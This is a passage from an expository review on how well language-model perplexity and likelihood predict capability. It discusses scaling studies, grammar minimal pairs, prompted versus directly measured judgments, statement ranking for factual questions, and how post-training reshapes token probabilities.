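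This limit excludes many of the comparisons people would like to make. Companies train their models on different and often secret text, so the correspondence gives no reason to expect that perplexity on a shared set of web pages will rank two companies' models correctly.

How strictly the data must match is less clear. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from one corpus, Dolma-3, in three ways. They trained some models on each document once and others on the same documents repeatedly, in some runs more than 60 times. They trained the rest on the documents together with paraphrases by a small language model, which recast them as questions, tables or other formats. They then measured each model's bits per byte on held-out documents from the corpus and compared it with two benchmark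 averages. For both averages, the models from all three kinds of training fell on a single curve.

Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts downstream capability independently of the training setup, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. All the models learned from documents in the same corpus or from paraphrases of them, so the experiment shows that the relationship holds when the presentation of the data varies somewhat. It does not show that the relationship holds when the content varies. One of the two averages used to measure capability is itself a likelihood measure, the bits per byte of the gold answers to GSM8K, TriviaQA (trivia questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and similar tests. The researchers used it because models this small get almost none of these questions right when they have to produce answers. The other is mean accuracy over five easier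 tests of reading comprehension, word prediction and simple reasoning. The experiment therefore does not test how well loss predicts the prompted accuracy of models that can do mathematics or write programs.

### Tasks that break the trend

Average performance across benchmarks can follow a smooth curve even when performance on many individual tasks does not. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on forecasts of task performance from loss. Such forecasts often assume that performance, after a mathematical transformation, is linear in loss, but a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, researchers have observed performance that stays flat and then jumps, that gets worse as loss falls, or that falls before it rises.

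The remaining 61% of cases may still be predictable, because a relation that bends smoothly can support good forecasts once its shape is known. But a developer with only small models sees just the beginning of the curve, where a task on which performance will soon improve can look the same as one on which it never will. The meta-analysis also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so a shape established in one setup may not hold in another.

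Chance can also make a trend irregular. A training run's initial weights and the order of its data are random, and both depend on a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models that were trained on addition with different seeds, then tested on length generalisation, which here means adding numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models doing well, others doing poorly, and few in between.

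By choosing seeds, the researchers could make the ability seem to appear either suddenly or gradually with size. It seems sudden if the small model comes from the low cluster and the next larger one from the high cluster, and gradual if both come from the same cluster. Someone who trains only one model of each size could therefore draw either conclusion from this same population.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in models of ordinary text. The study covered Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next token should be 9. A model counted as having the ability if 9 was its most probable next token at the end of training. At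 the smaller sizes, some seeds produced models that solved the task and others produced models that never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size solved it. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

Loss is unlikely to separate the successes from the failures among models of the same size. It is an average over very many tokens, few of which depend on completing this kind of repetition, and runs that differ only in seed usually end with similar losses. Du and colleagues' threshold would then be more a range than a single value, with success becoming more likely as loss falls until nearly every run succeeds.

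The likelihood of the correct token did not predict the improvement either. It stayed very low for most of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, just as the model began to answer correctly. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. When they copied the attention patterns of the 16 most relevant heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference. Accuracy is often a noisier measure than likelihood because it also depends on the wrong options, but that cannot explain a sudden change in the probability of the correct token, which came from a change in the model itself.

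### Lower loss and worse results after fine-tuning

Developers usually choose the pretraining settings that give the lowest loss, although most models are trained further before anyone uses them. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether this leads to the best final model. They varied weight decay, which slightly shrinks all of a model's weights at every training step, and kept the other settings fixed. Their models had up to 4 billion parameters and came from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on a task and tested it on new questions from that task. In six of the tasks, the models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

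The clearest reversal came from an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters that trained on 140 tokens for each parameter, which is seven times the usual ratio for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute:

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Perplexity | Average on the six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | 2.6088 | 13.6 | lowest of the three |
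| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | highest |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | in between |

The two lower losses are nearly equal, so choosing between those models by loss would mean little. The model with a weight decay of 1.0 is stronger evidence because it did noticeably better than the default model after fine-tuning, even though its perplexity is about 10% higher.

Lower loss still tended to go with better results in these experiments, but each group contained at most ten models, and Han and colleagues treat the correlations as only suggestive. A model with higher loss beat one with lower loss in three of the five groups. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues add that with very large models or very long training, the advantage of a clearly lower loss may outweigh any reduction in adaptability.

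They offer some possible reasons for the reversals. With higher weight decay, a simple classifier could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the model's internal activations, and models where the classifier worked well also did better after fine-tuning. Higher weight decay also reduced the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, a sign that the model had fitted the details of its training text less closely. Such a model may be easier to adapt even if it predicts text slightly less well.

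Since the models in each group shared their data, size and architecture, these results show a limit to how closely perplexity corresponds to capability. Models with equal loss on the same data might have similar abilities when pretraining ends but respond differently to fine-tuning, which matters for estimating what a model could do with stronger elicitation.

A more extreme case comes from chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in strings that represent a molecule's atoms and bonds. They then tested how well the models predicted 36 molecular properties, either after fine-tuning or with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the fixed model's activations.

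Loss fell steadily with larger models, more data and longer training, but performance did not always improve. Larger models generally did better on the properties. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, but beyond that it helped little or made results worse. Longer training was the least useful. For one model of 4.87 million parameters, Sagawa and Kojima compared 17 checkpoints from four passes through the data. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass, while loss continued to fall. With linear probes, lower loss went with worse performance on 26 of the 36 tasks. Two other measures proposed as substitutes for loss also did not predict the results.

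These models' results show that loss can fail to predict task performance even when the data come from a single field, because predicting the symbols in a molecule and predicting whether the molecule acts against HIV may require different knowledge. The results do not show that prompted accuracy falls as a language model's loss improves, since these models are small, fill in gaps instead of writing text from left to right, and are not prompted with questions.

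### Forecasting the effect of post-training

If overall loss is an unreliable guide to how well a model will adapt, a more specific likelihood measure might work better. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a base model that gives good responses a higher likelihood than worse ones will produce better responses after post-training. Post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards the responses its developers prefer. Li and colleagues reasoned that a base model that already favours these responses needs to change less.

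They built pairs of responses to requests for medical advice, legal and financial analysis, creative writing and help with complicated instructions. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a response that met every item on a list of criteria, such as accuracy, completeness, format and safety. It then wrote another of about the same length that broke between one and five of the criteria, while a second model, GPT-4.1, checked both. When people reviewed 100 of the 28,683 resulting items, they agreed with the labels 92% of the time. A base model's score is the share of pairs for which

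log P(better response | request) > log P(worse response | request).

Li and colleagues calculated this score for 16 base models with 4 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They compared it with the scores of the same models' instruction-trained versions on benchmarks of written responses. The correlations were above 0.9 in all four areas, and 0.91 for complicated instructions. By contrast, the base models' accuracy on MMLU and similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with the instruction-trained versions' scores on medical advice.

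It is unclear how much of this success is due to likelihood. The formula compares the probabilities of two complete responses, but the researchers also say that they labelled the responses A and B in random order, put two solved examples before each pair and set a maximum length for the model's output. These steps make sense if the model had to choose a letter, which would also test whether it could use the format. On legal and financial pairs, seven of the 16 models scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. These models may have failed to name either letter, or they may have assigned a higher probability to the flawed response.

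The correlations are imprecise. With 16 independent models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.97, and these models are not fully independent because several belong to the same families. They also differ enormously in size, which alone would produce some correlation, and the weak results for knowledge tests do not rule this out. Each developer also post-trained its own models. A developer that builds a good base model may also be good at post-training, which would strengthen the correlation without indicating how well the base model would perform if another developer post-trained it.

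A small experiment dealt with that last problem by giving three base models the same reinforcement learning on medical advice. Qwen2.5-14B ended up best, followed by Qwen3-4B and then Qwen2.5-7B, which is also the order of their scores on the medical pairs (63.6%, 53.9% and 40.7%). Ranking by size would have put the 4-billion-parameter model last. But with only three models, a useless measure would get the order right one time in six. Qwen3-4B also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, and many other measures might have picked up that difference.

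### Which conditions make loss a better guide

Comparing averages removes some of the conflict between these findings. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters through training on Japanese text, English text and code. They tested each checkpoint by prompting it with four solved examples and a new question. Scores rose over the long run, but in every category except translation they fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Answers to individual questions often switched between right and wrong until late in training, and larger models were no steadier than small ones.

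For the 13-billion-parameter model, the multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points over the last fifth of training, so two checkpoints from this period could easily differ by three or four points. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, because ups and downs in different categories partly cancel. Loss normally falls slowly at this stage, so it could track the overall score reasonably well and still predict almost none of the swings in a single category. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made scores steadier and, in most categories, slightly higher, which suggests that part of the poor fit between loss and task results is noise from testing a single checkpoint.

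Averaging over tasks hides whether a model has a particular ability, which is what a test for one dangerous ability must determine. If an ability is present in half of the training runs and absent in the other half, a mean over fifty tasks barely differs between the two halves.

Measuring likelihood on text from the task removes a different source of error. General loss mostly reflects words unrelated to the test, while the likelihood of a gold solution depends on the relevant subject matter. Still, in the one direct comparison of forecasts, by Schaeffer and colleagues, the equation based on gold-solution likelihood predicted no better overall than compute alone. The text also has to include the answer. Sagawa and Kojima measured their models' loss on the molecules used in the property tests, and it fell steadily along with the general loss, even where the predictions of properties got worse.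 Those strings contain the molecules but not their properties. Even the likelihood of the answer would not have predicted success on the repetition task in advance, since it stayed low until the model learned the task.

Keeping the training data fixed matters most when the likelihood comes from general text, because the data largely determine how well a given loss translates into results on a particular task. But fixed data alone are not enough for loss to predict task performance. Pythia models trained on the same data with different seeds still differed in single abilities at small sizes, although by 160 million parameters every seed led to a model that could complete the repetition. OLMo-2 models trained on the same data with different weight decay differed after fine-tuning, even when results were averaged over six tasks.

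## Grammar and plausibility judgments, measured both ways

To learn whether the probability a model gives a sentence predicts its answer to a question about that sentence, researchers have to measure both on the same model and the same sentences. Averages over whole benchmarks don't show this. Linguists have often taken both measurements to test what models know about grammar and about which events are plausible. They compare the probabilities a model gives two sentences, then ask it about those sentences.

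### Minimal pairs

The probability of a sentence depends far more on its words and topic than on its grammar. A model may well assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "Every child have studied" than to a grammatical sentence on a rare topic. Researchers therefore compare it with "Every child has studied", which differs only in the form of the verb. Two such sentences are called a minimal pair, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

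The words before the difference cancel out. Leaving aside the full stop, the difference in log-likelihood between the two sentences is

log [p(has | Every child) / p(have | Every child)] + log [p(studied | Every child has) / p(studied | Every child have)].

Suppose that "has" is 30 times as probable as "have" after "Every child", and that "studied" is 1.25 times as probable after "has" as after "have". The two terms are then 3.40 and 0.22, and the model passes with a margin of 3.62. The frequencies of the words "every" and "child" don't affect the margin.

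Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) gave this practice a theoretical basis in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They derived three predictions from simple assumptions about how corpus text is produced. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, differences in probability within pairs should correlate with differences in people's judgments, and probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not paired. Tests on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese confirmed all three. A low probability for a single sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model treats it as ungrammatical.

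### Direct comparison against questions

In 2023, Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with questions in four experiments:

| Task | Material | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | The last word of the text |
| Word comparison | 395 openings such as "The archer released the" | Whether "arrow" or "interview" is the likelier next word |
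| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs, one sentence at a time | Whether the sentence is good English |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs, both sentences together | Which sentence is better English |

For each task they used one direct measurement and three kinds of prompt. The first prompt was a simple question followed by the text. The second was an instruction that began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The third usually put the text before the question, so the text was further from where the model had to answer. They also scored the prompted answers by probability, for example by checking whether "Yes" was more probable than "No", so the results don't exactly measure prompted accuracy.

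The six models were three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. One of the few exceptions was that the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best after the instruction. Models that did better than chance when asked about grammar did even better when they saw both sentences at once. Direct measurement always uses both sentences, while a yes-or-no question about one sentence requires an absolute standard. Prompts that ask for a comparison of the two sentences are therefore a fairer test, and direct measurement gave better results than those prompts too.

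Hu and Levy tested no prompts with solved examples, which might have improved the answers. They also tested no chat models, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them. A small trial in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model had the opposite result on sentence comparison, where direct measurement was about 60% accurate and the questions about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence well.

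Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the two methods on knowledge of everyday events. They used the base and instruction-trained versions of three models with 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The hardest of their pairs swapped two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People rated the intended sentence as more plausible in 95% of these pairs. Mistral's accuracy depended heavily on the question:

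| Method | Base Mistral | Instruction-trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the two sentences | 82% | 73% |
| Asking which sentence is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
| Asking for a rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Asking whether each sentence is plausible (guessing gives 25%) | 14% | 46% |

Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all of these questions, although their log-likelihoods ranked 71% to 79% of the same pairs correctly. Prompting alone would have suggested that these two models had learned nothing about who usually tutors whom. But the instruction-trained Mistral did better with the best question than either version of Mistral did by log-likelihood, so log-likelihood can also underestimate what a model can distinguish.

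### Larger models and more languages

Both comparisons used models that are small or old by current standards. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 English minimal pairs, using eight different questions. Every model beat chance with both methods. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and asking was more accurate for models with 70 billion or more. The same reversal occurs on factual questions. Song and colleagues suspect that larger and newer models understand the questions better.

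Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. They tested 23 models from six families, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 121,305 minimal pairs. All the pairs test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject, so the results may not hold for other parts of grammar. In the prompted test, the model had to generate "1" or "2" to indicate which sentence was grammatical, with any reasoning mode switched off.

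The gap is accuracy by direct measurement minus accuracy when asked, in percentage points. The table shows it for the largest model in each family, with the languages grouped by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages:

| Model | Post-trained: over 100 billion tokens (7 languages) | Post-trained: 1 to 100 billion (38) | Post-trained: 10 million to 1 billion (20) | Post-trained: 10 million or fewer (36) | Base: all 101 languages |
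|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 12.0 | 26.4 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 27.7 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 7.4 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −6.6 | −9.1 | −4.4 | −4.2 | 1.2 |

Chen and Jumelet say the gap occurs mainly in well-resourced languages. In the languages with the least text, these post-trained models averaged only 62.5% by direct measurement, where guessing gives 50%, so they had little knowledge that a question could fail to elicit. But the gap does not grow steadily with the amount of text. Three of the six models have their largest gap in the third group, and Qwen 3.5 has its largest in the languages with the least text.

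The gap exists before post-training. Across 23 base models and the four groups of languages, it was positive in 87 of 92 cases, and languages with a large gap in a base model tended to have a large gap after post-training too. The gap is often smaller in larger models. In the seven languages with the most text, the gap for the base versions of Gemma 3 fell from 47 points at 1 billion parameters to 7 points at 27 billion.

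Gemma 4 is the most important exception for interpreting direct measurement. In those seven languages, post-training lowered the largest Gemma 4 model's accuracy by direct measurement from 98.9% to 91.8%, but its accuracy when prompted barely changed (98.5% before and 98.4% after). Prompting scored higher after post-training because the model's sentence probabilities became a worse guide to grammar, not because its answers improved. In one English pair that it had ranked correctly before post-training, it now gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the version with "remain".

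Chen and Jumelet treat such losses as damage to the model's grammatical competence, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 98.4% when the model is asked for a judgment. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, because they scored base models on plain text but placed the sentences inside a chat template for post-trained models. Post-training makes certain kinds of text likely inside that template, and an isolated test sentence is probably not one of them. Scoring the post-trained models on plain text as well would help separate this effect from a real loss of competence.

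Direct measurement was also more accurate when a short statement naming the language came before each sentence. When the statement was written in that language, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.0% for the largest base models and from 78.3% to 80.6% for their post-trained versions. For post-trained models, the gains tended to be larger in languages with little available text. This fits Hu and Levy's explanation of their Mandarin result. A sentence's probability without context is not always the most favourable measurement.

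### Agreement on individual sentences

Because two methods can have similar accuracy and still fail on different sentences, Hu and Levy also correlated the size of a model's preference under direct measurement with its size under each kind of prompt. The correlation weakened as the task or the prompt moved further from predicting the next word. It was strongest when the model had to predict a missing last word right after the text, and weaker when it had to choose between two numbered sentences.

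Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Raw agreement would be misleading because two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. In their grammar experiment kappa was about 0.25, so a model's directly measured preference did little to predict which pairs it would get wrong when asked. On the 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, the correlation between the size of the directly measured preference and the size of the prompted one never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

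They then tested whether models can introspect, that is, whether they answer based on their own sentence probabilities. If so, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than a very similar model's. Some of the OLMo-2 models in the study differed only in their random seed, and each one's answers matched the others' probabilities about as well as its own. Across all pairs of models, the match between one model's answers and the other's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra advantage when both were the same model.

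The test could miss a small advantage of this kind, because twins assign nearly the same probabilities. The researchers repeated it with word prediction, including on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models had no correct answer that could make their outputs match. They again found no advantage. They acknowledge that larger closed models might differ. In the models they tested, the answers contain information about grammar, but they are not reports of the model's sentence probabilities.

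### Which words produce the preference

A model can prefer the grammatical sentence for reasons unrelated to the grammar being tested. In the pair about the child who studied, nearly all of the invented margin (3.40 of 3.62) came from the verb form, as it should. If most of it had come from "studied", the model would have passed without showing that it had learned agreement.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, checked this in base models from four families, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They put both sentences of a pair into one prompt with labels, for example marking "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and the version with "himself" as ungrammatical. They then swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. They counted a model as right if the correctly labelled prompt had the lower perplexity. They also calculated how much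 each token's perplexity changed between the two prompts, and what share of the total change came from the deciding words.

The deciding words usually mattered more than other words but never explained the whole change, and high accuracy did not go with a high share. A second measure subtracted a typical token's share from the average share of the deciding words. It reached at most about 50% for pronouns and for pairs that test whether a noun can refer to a living thing, but sometimes reached 100% for pairs that test whether a sentence is ambiguous. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues that aren't linguistically relevant, and that benchmark accuracy overstates their linguistic skill.

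The 50% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The pronoun pairs have two deciding words, "himself" and "herself", so their average share would be 50% before the subtraction even if they explained the entire change. In a control task, the measure peaked at about 60%, although the one real word among nonsense words should have explained everything. The first measure has no such ceiling, but it counts every small fluctuation elsewhere in the prompt as unexplained. The labels also make this test different from comparing two bare sentences. In the bare pronoun pair, the words before the pronoun are identical, so only the pronoun and the full stop can contribute to the difference.

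When the deciding word comes before the end of a sentence, the words after it can distort the sentence's score, a problem avoided by scoring only the deciding word. Kauf and colleagues tested the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after a context in which the girl had dressed up as a canary and after one in which she was merely a cute child. In such items, the probability of the deciding word, here "beak", was higher after the canary-type context 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher only 76% to 84% of the time. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is less surprising even without the costume, so the later words partly cancel the difference.

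Even a preference that comes from the right word can reflect only word frequency, since "child has" is more common than "child have". Harder pairs put another noun between the subject and the verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that relied on the nearest noun would favour "is", so a preference for "are" is better evidence that it has learned agreement. Measuring probabilities directly avoids the demands of answering a question, but the strength of a correct preference as evidence of grammatical knowledge depends on how well the pairs rule out such shortcuts.

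### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, their stable knowledge of a language, from performance, which can suffer from distraction or lack of time. Hu and Levy propose a similar distinction for language models, in which competence corresponds to the probabilities a model gives to sentences and performance corresponds to its replies to prompts.

Roni Katzir, who argues that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, rejects the distinction. As Hu and Levy quote him, a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". They take his reason to be that the same weights and context always give the same next-word probabilities, so a model, unlike a person, can't use extra time to correct a slip.

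A model can answer a question about a sentence wrongly even when its sentence probabilities reflect the relevant rule. In the seven languages with the most text, the post-trained Llama 3 model was right on 95% of pairs when judged by its sentence probabilities, but on only 72% when asked. Sentence probabilities can also miss distinctions a model is able to make, since Gemma 4 and the instruction-trained Mistral were more accurate when asked. If competence means everything a model can reliably tell apart, neither method alone captures it. Success with either method on well-built pairs is evidence of an ability, while failure with only one is inconclusive.

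Accuracy figures can't settle whether the direct measurement or the prompted one should count as the model's competence. Both use the same model's next-token probabilities, the first for the words of the sentence and the second for the answer to a question about it. Katzir could accept every result and still reply that a model unable to use a distinction in its answers lacks part of a speaker's competence.

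His claim that more time and resources don't help a model is easier to test. Hu and Levy point out that solved examples in the prompt, or reasoning written out before the answer, can correct a model's errors. Written reasoning gives the model more computation and new text to work from, much like giving a person more time. The main comparisons here all took the model's answer without letting it reason first, so they don't show how much of the grammar gap would remain if it did.

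## Question answering, measured both ways

Statement ranking applies the idea behind minimal pairs to factual questions by comparing a true sentence with false ones that share most of its words. In September 2026, Bondielli and colleagues used it on 95 openly available models and compared the results with the same models' prompted answers. The models had about 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters; 45 were base models and 50 had further training to follow instructions.

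### Ranking statements and answering questions

The 88,910 multiple-choice questions came from ten public datasets on subjects such as school science, common sense, health and popular misconceptions. They have 5.35 options on average, and guessing would get about a fifth of them right. For each question, the language model gpt-oss-20b wrote one affirmative sentence per option. If the question contained a blank, the model filled it in. Otherwise it turned the question into a statement, following patterns such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is [answer]". The researchers discarded a question if the model wrote the wrong number of sentences, which was rare except in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with nine or ten options per question.

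In a sample of 900 questions, two other language models judged that 99% of the statements kept the meaning of the original question and answer. One of them also found that the statements for a question followed a single pattern 95% of the time. Both checks relied on language models, but the results suggest that bad rewriting isn't a major source of error.

Statement accuracy is the share of questions on which the true statement has the lowest perplexity. For prompted accuracy, the researchers showed the model the question with all its lettered options and used greedy decoding. Neither test let the model reason.

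Statement accuracy rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Base and instruction-trained models followed nearly the same curve. Prompted accuracy was often lower than statement accuracy in small models, but it rose much faster, by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling in size, and was far higher in large models. It caught up with statement accuracy at a much smaller size in instruction-trained models than in base models. It also caught up at a larger size on SciQ than on OpenBookQA. SciQ is a set of science questions on which statement accuracy was already between 65% and 85%.

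The format is probably why small models do badly when prompted. To reply with a letter, a model has to read a list of answers, compare them, match the best one to its label and stop. A model with 135 million parameters can assign a higher probability to a true sentence about clouds than to a false one without any of these skills. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in one model early in its training.

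Some of the prompted scores may be too low. Bondielli and colleagues meant to exclude reasoning models, but their list includes post-trained Qwen3 models with an optional reasoning mode. If that mode was on, the 15-token limit would have cut these models off before they answered.

### What showing the options changes

Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control on 51 models with 135 million to 67 billion parameters. They put the question and all its options in the prompt and measured the likelihood of each option as a continuation, as in ordinary option scoring. Accuracy by this method rose with model size, whereas the curve for statements was flat. It rose at about the same rate as prompted accuracy, and the difference between the slopes was not statistically significant (p = 0.58), though that doesn't prove the slopes are equal.

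The control, option scoring, is also a likelihood measure. The experiment therefore shows that likelihoods of bare statements scale differently from measurements made with the question and options in view, but not that likelihood in general scales differently from prompting. Bondielli and colleagues accept this and treat option scoring as relying on the same answer-selection skill as prompting.

Prompting may have an advantage partly because showing the options makes the task easier. A model can rule some of them out and infer how specific the answer should be. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on the harder ARC questions, Mistral-7B scored far higher with the options in the prompt than without them, even though it generated no text in either case.

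The comparison lacks a condition in which the model receives the question but not the options. That condition would show whether the difference from statement ranking comes mostly from asking a question, in which case accuracy would rise steeply with model size, or from showing the options, in which case it would stay flat. Bondielli and colleagues left out such intermediate versions because they bring back part of the context that statement ranking is meant to remove.

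Across the 51 models, accuracy by option scoring correlated moderately with prompted accuracy (0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7). This is low, since both rise with model size, which alone would produce some correlation. Option scoring therefore followed the general trend in prompted accuracy but did not reliably rank individual models. The setup may partly explain this, because all the models in the control received the prompt written for base models, which may have suited some instruction-trained models badly. A model can also give the right option the highest likelihood and then reply in a form that the marking rule rejects.

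### The weight of the shared words

Wording can also lower statement accuracy. The statements for one question share most of their words, but these words cancel out, as they do in a minimal pair, only if the statements have the same number of tokens. Perplexity averages over the whole statement, so when one option is longer than another, the evaluator divides the log-probability of the shared words by a different token count for each.

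Suppose, with invented numbers, that two statements begin with the same ten tokens. The correct option adds one token with a negative log-likelihood of 4, and the wrong option adds two tokens with a total of 5. The wrong option is less probable as a whole. Which statement has the lower average, and so the lower perplexity, depends on how predictable the ten shared tokens are:

| | Shared tokens hard to predict (total 30) | Shared tokens easy to predict (total 5) |
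|---|---|---|
| Correct statement | 34 / 11 = 3.09 | 9 / 11 = 0.82 |
| Wrong statement | 35 / 12 = 2.92 | 10 / 12 = 0.83 |
| Lower perplexity | wrong | correct |

An unusually phrased question makes the wrong option score higher, even though the model's preference between the two options hasn't changed. Competition between different wordings of an answer adds similar noise. A larger model that has learned more facts would still make many of these errors, so its statement accuracy could level off even while its knowledge grew.

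The same averaging affects another of the paper's findings. In most models, the best and second-best statements had almost the same perplexity, which Bondielli and colleagues take as a sign that the models' preferences are diffuse. But averaging over a long statement can make a strong preference for one answer look weak. If two statements of 20 tokens differ only in the last token, which is seven times as probable in one as in the other, the averages differ by about 0.1, and the perplexities might be 10 and 11.

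### Does post-training change the preferences?

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction training mostly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer, and changes the preferences themselves much less. Two results support this conclusion. The statement curves for base and instruction-trained models are nearly identical, and instruction-trained models do well on prompts at smaller sizes.

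This conclusion warrants caution for three reasons. First, if wording limits statement accuracy, that accuracy would hardly change even if training did change which facts a model favours. Second, the researchers fitted one curve to all the base models and another to all the instruction-trained ones, so differences between model families may hide changes in individual models. Comparing each base model with its own instruction-trained version would be more convincing, and their list contains many such pairs. Third, prompted accuracy rises about as steeply with size in base models as in instruction-trained ones, so whatever produces that rise was there before post-training. Post-training seems to let smaller models reach the same accuracy without making the rise steeper.

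Post-training also changes some probabilities a great deal, particularly at the start of a reply. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied how models begin their solutions to the GSM8K word problems. The first token is usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". Kim and No ranked the possible openers by probability, forced the model to begin with each of the top 20 in turn and let it finish the solution normally. These are the results for four post-trained models:

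| Model | Probability of top opener | Probability of 20th opener | Correct after top opener | Correct after 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The instruction-trained Gemma 4 almost always begins its solutions the same way, although it is just as accurate when forced to begin differently. Its base version spreads its probability over more openers, and its accuracy falls from 70.0% after the most likely opener to 55.3% after the 20th most likely. An opener's probability therefore helps predict whether the base model's solution will be correct, but it has almost no predictive value after post-training.

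Kim and No also observed the top opener's probability rise during reinforcement learning. They suggest this happens because the algorithm credits a correct answer to every token of the solution, including the opener. The most common opener appears in the largest number of correct solutions, so it gets the most credit, whether or not it helped. They don't claim that this explains Gemma 4, since comparing its base and finished versions can't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

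This kind of sharpening can distort the likelihood of a gold solution. If the solution begins with Gemma 4's 20th opener, its log-likelihood is about 15 lower than it would be with the top opener, other things being equal, even though the model solves the problems equally often after either. But Gemma 4 gets nearly all of GSM8K right, and a model that good may recover from almost any opening. Openers can still matter for other models, since Qwen3.6-27B lost six points. The results also cover only openers, so the probability of a final answer after the reasoning could still be informative.

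Instruction training appears to narrow other choices as well. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how a model chooses a number, and calculated the probability of each candidate directly instead of sampling. This could show whether the sampling software caused the uneven choices. Cutting off the least probable tokens, a common sampling setting, changed the distribution only slightly, so the preferences were already in the model's probabilities.

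The evidence that post-training mostly preserves a model's preferences therefore covers only plain statements outside a conversation. Inside the chat template, where the model writes its replies, post-training can change the probabilities drastically. Much of that change may be in style, with little effect on which facts the model favours, but an evaluator who reads probabilities at the start of a reply still has to account for it.

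### Reading only the first token

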